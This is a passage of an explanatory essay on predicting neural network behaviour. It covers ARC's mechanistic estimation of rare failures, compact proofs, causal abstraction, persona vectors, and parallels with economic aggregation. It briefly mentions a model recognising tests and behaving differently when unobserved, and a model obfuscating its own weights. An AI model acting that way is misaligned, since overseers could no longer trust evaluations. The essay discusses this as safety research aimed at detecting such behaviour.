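Estimating this average by sampling would take about 340,000 random inputs for a typical error of 0.001. The average of a weighted sum of such neurons is just as easy to calculate, because averages add. If each neuron's output averages 0.399, then three times one output plus twice another averages 5 × 0.399, or about 1.99, even if the two neurons are correlated.

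The next layer is harder. Suppose a later neuron takes the output of neuron A minus the output of neuron B and applies a ReLU to the difference. A and B each average 0.399, so the difference always averages zero. But the later neuron's average output depends on how A and B are related:

| Inputs to A and B | Average output of the later neuron |
|---|---|
| Always equal | 0 |
| Independent | 0.282 |
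| Always opposite | 0.399 |

A calculation that tracks only averages cannot distinguish these cases, so it also needs to track how neurons vary together. Even with the correct mean and variance of the difference in the independent case, assuming a bell curve would give 0.329, which is 17% too high. The true distribution has a spike at zero because A and B are both silent a quarter of the time.

### Following a distribution through the layers

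In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with these complications with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to some maximum order K. A higher K is usually more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 16.8 million third-order ones, counting every ordering of the neurons.

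Wu and colleagues applied the method to untrained MLPs with random weights. It works best when the layers are wide, because each neuron then adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. At width n, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so when K is 3, doubling the width cuts the error to about an eighth. They also proved that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof ignores constant factors and covers only polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU.

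In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to lose to sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often lost to sampling in running time because their code was not optimised.

The method's difficulty with depth is a serious weakness for use on language models, which have dozens of layers. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd held a contest to improve on the method. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. But in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers, the most successful methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box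 Estimation Challenge is live*. One contestant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that an improved sampler scored 23 times better than their own analytic method.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another contestant's survey of the entries, describes a better mechanistic method. This method cut the error at the last layer by 77% compared with ordinary third-order cumulants, but its error was still almost eight times that of a carefully arranged sample of inputs. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give calculation a better chance. By September, one entry that used cumulants had an error within about 25% of the lowest on the public leaderboard, though it needed more computation than the leading entries.

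### One failure in a billion

Calculation would be most valuable for rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion and answers a billion prompts a day, it will fail about once a day. Suppose p is the probability of failure and N is the number of random prompts in a test. When p is small, the typical error of the estimate, as a multiple of p, is about

1/√(pN)

To estimate a one-in-a-billion failure rate to within about 10%, a developer would need to run the model 100 billion times. With a million runs, the typical error would be about 32 times the true rate. Guessing zero would be more accurate, as it is whenever the true rate is below one divided by the number of runs.

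Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a model could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and someone understands the model well enough to know that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

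As with combining several safeguards, the calculation depends on whether the three conditions are independent. If a single fault causes all three, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. We therefore need to know how the parts interact to calculate the probability instead of measuring it by running the model.

In 2024, ARC researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton made an early attempt to estimate how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would choose a particular unlikely token. One method fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to values too extreme to have appeared in the sample. The other, importance sampling, searched for inputs likely to produce the token, then corrected the estimate for favoring those inputs. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which works by running the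 model, did best. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models, including MLPs with random weights, as Hilton explains in his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*.

The results for these simpler networks were better. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function in their four-layer networks with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, which it rarely did. They estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With the same amount of computation, the typical error of ordinary sampling would be about ten times the true probability. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around one in 50 million.

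### Distrusting what nobody has checked

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid sampling even when sampling is more accurate. Its researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

Suppose a network takes 20 binary inputs, which have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A rough analysis of the weights suggests that the network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 combinations tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, unless it also had an explanation of why the other combinations should give 1.

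If the network always outputs 1, the second answer is absurd. But a model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, can behave well on every sample and differently elsewhere, so assuming that the samples are representative would be dangerous. An estimator that relies only on the weights would avoid this error but could make others if its account of the weights were incomplete.

ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues call a version of this conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

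According to the Alignment Research Center, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. An explanation that large would hardly count as one by the standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want explanations to be shorter than what they explain. Success would therefore show that the parts can be used to predict the whole, but it might not help people understand the network any better.

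### Second-largest numbers

Training makes mechanistic estimation harder because it can create relations between neurons that are very unlikely to arise by chance. For example, three signals might each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, while their product is always +1. Any two look independent, so a method that tracks only averages and pairs would estimate that all three are +1 an eighth of the time, but the true figure is a quarter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that such higher-order relations can become much more important in a trained network. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million sets of three, and far more sets of four or more, so a method needs information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect this information during training.

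The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts on three very small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. All three are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and reuse the same weights at each step.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and receives two numbers, x and y. If we plot each pair as a point on a plane, the right answer changes at the line x = y. The researchers showed from the weights that the network's own dividing line is almost the same, so it makes mistakes only in the thin wedges between the two lines. The size of the wedges gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

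The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid repeating similar calculations.

The researchers could not turn what they knew about the third network into an accuracy estimate that was competitive with sampling. This network has 432 parameters, receives ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers understood some of its 16 neurons. One holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and others help work out what the maximum would be without a particular number. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the original network's other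 11 neurons had too many connections to untangle, and the approximations in the parts they did understand introduced errors.

This is discouraging for the bottom-up view, because the researchers had readable neurons and a sensible algorithm and still could not calculate how often a very small network makes mistakes, which is easy to estimate by sampling. However, the test was to estimate average accuracy, which is what sampling does best. A rough calculation might still be useful for failures that sampling would never find.

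### Proofs of accuracy

A proof gives more certainty than an estimate. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied whether understanding a model makes it possible to prove that the model is accurate with less computation. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works.

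A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, an attention head that attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. One can therefore check how much more strongly the head attends to each number than to each smaller one, and whether it copies every number correctly, instead of checking complete lists. A table of every pair of values has only 4,096 entries. The proof then has to show that these facts guarantee the right answer on most lists.

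Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to higher guaranteed accuracy. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy therefore give a precise way to measure the quality of an explanation.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights that the explanation did not cover. Suppose the right answer scores 5 units higher than the next-best answer, and 100 small unexplained terms could each shift that gap by 0.1 in either direction. Unrelated terms would mostly cancel, but a proof with no other information about them must allow for all 100 reducing the gap, by a total of 10. The proof therefore cannot guarantee the right answer, even if the model never makes a mistake.

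Mechanistic estimates avoid this problem by treating unexplained terms as unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. This makes them less pessimistic than proofs, but they provide no guarantee. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later extended compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress towards more complicated tasks, but the networks are still tiny.

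### When finding the circuit is the expensive part

All these methods need someone to find the relevant structure first. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, so nobody can check them all to find the smallest circuit responsible for a behaviour. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of this search in MLPs and proved that many are intractable. Under standard assumptions in computer science, this means no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Finding an approximate answer is often just as hard. They also identified more modest searches that are feasible.

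For example, suppose a researcher wants a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on one prompt. The researcher can remove neurons one at a time until removing any remaining neuron would change the answer. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 5,050 tests. The remaining neurons form a working circuit, but a completely different and much smaller one may exist.

The search is hard in the worst case, but it may not be hard in trained networks. Finding the best weights for a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet developers routinely train useful networks. The results do rule out any method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network. A researcher who uses a shortcut therefore needs separate evidence that it works on the network being studied.

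The worst case would matter more if someone, or the model itself, had arranged the weights to hide something. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms, which would give its researchers information that the finished weights might not reveal.

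Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Irreducibility does not directly contradict this, because he is mostly concerned with statistical behaviour, not the exact result of every run. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so explaining a network might be about as hard as training it. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

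## Can a few summary variables replace the parts?

If a few measurements of a whole network predicted its behaviour just as well, there would be no need to calculate that behaviour from the network's weights. Temperature is a familiar summary variable that predicts when water will boil without any information about individual molecules. Economists and systems theorists have found summary variables for much messier systems and can partly explain why they work.

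### Blocks that settle quickly

Suppose two distant towns have two bakeries each. Bread costs £1.00 and £1.40 in the first town, and £2.00 and £2.40 in the second. Every day each baker moves 40% of the way towards the local rival's price and 1% of the way towards the other town's average. The 40p gap within each town shrinks to 19% of its size each day, so after three days it is about a quarter of a penny. The £1 gap between the towns' averages shrinks by only 2% a day and is still 50p after 34 days. From the fourth day on, the two towns' average prices are enough to forecast all four bakers' prices.

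In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) analysed systems made of blocks with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. They behave like independent blocks plus an aggregate system with one variable per block. An economist can study one block and ignore the rest in the short run, but in the long run the blocks affect one another, though only through their aggregates. According to the blog post *Complex systems* (2011), Simon thought that social systems generally have this structure, most obviously formal organisations.

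The result depends on the links between blocks being weak. If the bakers also moved 40% of the way towards the other town's average, the gaps between neighbouring bakeries and the gap between towns would both shrink to a fifth of their size each day, so both would matter for equally long.

Ordinary neural networks may be more like this second case. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue on general grounds, without measuring it, that dense connections let many features interact at once, which makes it hard to separate a network into weakly interacting parts. They also describe an experiment in which other researchers penalised connections between neurons during training. The networks became more modular and performed only slightly worse, but the tasks were small.

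A transformer may also finish computing before a few averages are enough to describe it. In the example, the averages are enough only after each town has had a few days to settle, but a token passes through each layer just once.

### One number for a whole distribution of wealth

Economists who model unequal households need a summary variable. How much a household should save depends on future wages and interest rates. Those depend on the economy's total capital, which depends on how much everyone else saves. So in principle, every household would have to know what every other household owns.

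Krusell and Smith tried a drastic shortcut in 1998. Their households forecast from average wealth alone:

log(next period's average) = a + b × log(this period's average)

The rule used one pair of values for a and b in good times and another in bad times. Krusell and Smith simulated the economy, fitted a and b to the results, gave the new values to the households, and repeated these steps until the rule matched the economy it produced. The final rule accounted for more than 99.999% of the variation. Economists call this result approximate aggregation.

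It works because these households nearly meet Gorman's condition. All but the poorest save about the same share of an extra pound, and the poorest own too little to affect the total much. Suppose the poorest hold 1% of all wealth and keep 80p of each pound they own until the next period, while everyone else keeps 96p. If the poorest households' share doubled to 2%, the total carried over would fall by less than 0.2%.

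Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality*, studied an economy where average wealth is not enough to predict behavior. Households can keep savings in a form that is easy to spend, or in assets that pay more but are costly to sell. Some choose to hold all their wealth in these assets and spend whatever they earn. Even if they are rich, they respond to extra income as poor households do. Two economies with the same average wealth can behave differently if one has more of these households.

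The model matches two facts about real consumption that had been hard to reproduce in models with a single household. People's spending responds to predictable changes in income, yet total spending is much smoother than income. When Ahn and colleagues simulated a fall in the productivity of unskilled workers, or a rise in the productivity of machines, total consumption responded very differently than in the single-household version.

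The 99.999% fit came from an economy without these households, so it could not have revealed this. Ahn and colleagues still did not track every household. They used a computer to search for the few summaries of the distribution that households need for their forecasts, whereas Krusell and Smith had guessed that the average would be enough and then checked. Average wealth summarized this economy poorly, but a longer list of summaries worked.

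### Traders who bid at random

Krusell and Smith's households plan ahead carefully, but *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) found that one kind of market is efficient even when its traders don't plan at all.

They began with students trading in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a sale happens when a bid and an ask meet. One market had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer knew only what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew only what it would cost them. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

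Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with programs. A seller's program asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. They still achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he suspected a software bug and spent months looking for it.

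A small example shows why random bidding loses so little of the possible gain. Suppose two buyers value a unit at £10 and £6, and two sellers have costs of £2 and £7. The best outcome is for the £10 buyer to buy from the £2 seller, for a gain of £8. If the £6 buyer buys from the £2 seller first, that sale gains £4, and the £10 buyer can still buy from the £7 seller for a gain of £3, making a total of £7, or 88% of the maximum. In a simplified model that Sunder describes, the expected gain never falls below about 80% of the maximum, even with an unlimited number of traders who would not trade in the best outcome.

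Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute Gode and Sunder's conclusion that the efficiency comes largely from the rules of the auction. The programs never bid more than a unit is worth to them, which Gode and Sunder treat as a budget limit that the market imposes. But an auctioneer can only stop buyers from spending money they do not have. If a buyer has £20 and wants to pay £15 for something worth £10 to them, the auctioneer cannot tell that they would make a loss. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a property of the traders, and when Gode and Sunder removed it, the market was no longer efficient. The objection seems right, although refusing to trade at a loss is a very weak requirement compared with the careful optimisation that economists usually assume.

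The random programs did less well on prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. For programs with a simple form of learning, it was 1.74. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can also be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. So one can predict the gains from trade while knowing almost nothing about the traders, but a stable price requires traders who learn.

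Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested random traders against real data. They wanted to explain the spread, which is the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell a share and the highest at which anyone offers to buy. If orders arrive at random, the average spread should be

spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), where f(ε) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86 × ε^(3/4)

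Here μ is the rate at which impatient traders buy or sell immediately, α is the rate at which patient traders post offers and wait, δ is the rate at which they cancel those offers, and σ is the size of an order. Doubling α halves the spread. If σδ/μ starts at 1, doubling μ widens the spread by about 30%.

Farmer and colleagues derived the formula before they looked at the data, which covered 11 shares on the London Stock Exchange over 21 months. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the spread across shares. A second formula accounted for 76% of the variation in how fast prices drifted. But the sample is small, and the researchers measured the orders and the spreads over the same months, so these results are not forecasts. Farmer and colleagues compare the formulas to the gas law, which gives a gas's pressure from its volume and temperature. If a new tax changed how often people posted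 offers, someone would have to predict the new rates before using the formula to calculate the new spread. Farmer and colleagues also accept that intelligent traders are essential for explaining the level of prices.

These totals are regular even though the individuals differ or behave at random. But researchers had to establish this separately for each total and each kind of economy. For example, they could not have inferred from the general idea of aggregation that average wealth is enough when there is one kind of asset but not when there are two.

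### Testing a simpler description of a network

Interpretability researchers use a formal method called causal abstraction to check whether a simpler description is good enough. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and copies the activations that supposedly hold S, which should be 9. The researcher then inserts them while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If the description is right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

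Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and Huang and colleagues' method for predicting right answers also uses it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the description is an exact abstraction of the network, and anything lower means it is approximate. In practice, researchers working on large language models aim for an approximate abstraction.

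The theory also makes clear what a simpler description leaves out. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), one can build a description of this kind from a detailed one with three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and treating different values as the same. Average wealth involves the last two, because it merges all households into one variable and treats every distribution with the same average as identical. This is safe only if the ignored differences never affect the result. Total income fails for the tenant and the landlord, because it ignores which of them receives the money. (The economic examples are not in the paper.)

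To run the test, a researcher must translate the network's activations into the variables of the simpler description. Most studies allow only linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without some such limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. The adding network illustrates roughly why. If its activations still contain x, y and z, a powerful enough translator can compute x + y, x × y or any other function of them. The researcher would then be crediting the network with a computation that the translator performed.

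A linear translation is much more restricted. It could still add x and y, but not multiply them. However, it may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. The paper finds no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow, so a high score is good evidence only if the translation is simple.

Researchers also have to decide which swaps to try, since a thousand prompts give about a million ordered pairs. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that newer search methods have made these tests practical for large language models, where researchers use accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. But an accuracy of 95% could mean that one swap in 20 fails at random, or that the description is always wrong about one kind of prompt. Someone who wants to rely on the description in new conditions needs to know which of these is true.

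### Persona vectors

Causal abstraction can test a proposed summary variable, but somebody has to propose one first. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors as summaries of a language model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as a tendency to flatter. An automated procedure collects one group of answers that show the trait and another group that do not, and records the model's activations for both. The vector is the difference between the averages:

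v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Researchers can use the vector to monitor or change the trait, much as Zou and colleagues used their direction for truthfulness. Suppressing a trait this way can partly undo unwanted effects of fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict what fine-tuning would do. They measured how far the answers in a training set point along v, and subtracted the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers average 2.5 and the model's own answers average 1.0, the data should push the model towards the trait. This difference, measured before any training, helped to predict which datasets would make a model more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts, including some datasets with no obvious connection to the trait, as in emergent misalignment.

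This is a strict forecast, so it is more useful than most of what researchers have done with components. But it ranks datasets better than it predicts how much a model will change, and the experiments used fairly small open models. Wang, Xu and colleagues' related method also had trouble predicting the size of the effect. A developer has to name a trait before computing its vector.

Other researchers have tried to cover personality more systematically. They computed ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe people, and found that they could combine traits by adding the vectors. This gives some hope that a handful of numbers could describe a model's character. However, psychologists chose those five dimensions because they capture how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways.

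### Theories that leave out the circuits

Scaling laws do not use a network's internals at all. Within a family of similar architectures, a trained model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For the number of parameters N, the law looks like

loss ≈ c / N^α

when data and computation are plentiful. If α were 0.1, for example, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21% lower. Developers use such laws to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. They have to measure α by training smaller models, because nobody can yet reliably calculate it from the data and the architecture.

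In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to build on such regularities. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would describe training the way mechanics describes moving objects, mostly in terms of averages and other coarse quantities.

One of their best examples concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves as the weights change, in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope is then sw, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to

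(1 − ηs) × w

If s is greater than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, and w overshoots zero by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it, because larger swings push the network towards places where the loss curves less sharply. The sharpness late in training can therefore be predicted from the learning rate, without examining individual neurons, for networks of quite different designs.

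Ignoring individual neurons has also helped developers choose learning rates. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size, which is expensive for large models. Theorists studied networks of unlimited width, where only the distribution of neurons matters, and worked out how to adjust the training settings so that the best learning rate for a small model stays close to the best for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes.

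Networks built from different parts can even behave almost identically. Researchers trained image generators with two different architectures, a transformer and a convolutional design called a U-Net, and gave both the same random noise as a starting point. They produced nearly the same images. The architecture seems to have mattered less than what the two had in common, rather as Gode and Sunder's market did about as well with random programs as with students. (This comparison is not in either paper.)

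Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of networks do not follow a simple law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. They also accept that learning mechanics cannot answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, loss and sharpness do not show whether a model will lie to a user. They expect learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology, with each helping the other.

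### When a summary stops working

Knowing how the parts work can be useful even if it doesn't improve a summary variable's everyday forecasts, because it may show when those forecasts will fail. Krusell and Smith's average works because nearly all the wealth belongs to households that save in similar ways. Anyone who knows this can see that the average will forecast poorly in an economy where many wealthy households spend everything they earn. Similarly, Cliff and Bruten could use the random traders' bidding rule to work out roughly how far the average price would be from the theoretical one.

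A persona vector could fail in ways that its score would not reveal. It contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of answers. If the malicious answers were also ruder, the vector would partly measure rudeness and might miss a model that was malicious but polite. A researcher could check for this by tracing which neurons and attention heads write along the vector and what they respond to. Testing the vector on polite malicious answers would be quicker, but the researcher would first have to suspect that rudeness was a problem.

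Evidence that such knowledge helps with networks is still limited. It helped in Huang and colleagues' price task, where checking the mechanism held up better than a fitted probe when the currency symbol changed. Howe also used it to repair a forecast of sudden generalisation that had failed under a new training method.

Seet and colleagues point out that people can control a system without understanding it, as doctors do when they use deep brain stimulation to change a patient's behaviour. They think adding a vector to a model's activations can likewise control the model, as long as the relation between the vector and the behaviour is roughly linear and stable. Where it is not, the method may fail, and a developer who doesn't know what keeps the relation stable can find those failures only by trial and error.

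Finding out what a summary variable depends on should be much easier than explaining the whole network. To judge whether average wealth will be enough, an economist mainly needs to know how households' saving changes with their wealth, and can ignore almost everything else about them. Researchers do not yet know which facts about a network's components they would need to make the same judgment about persona vectors.
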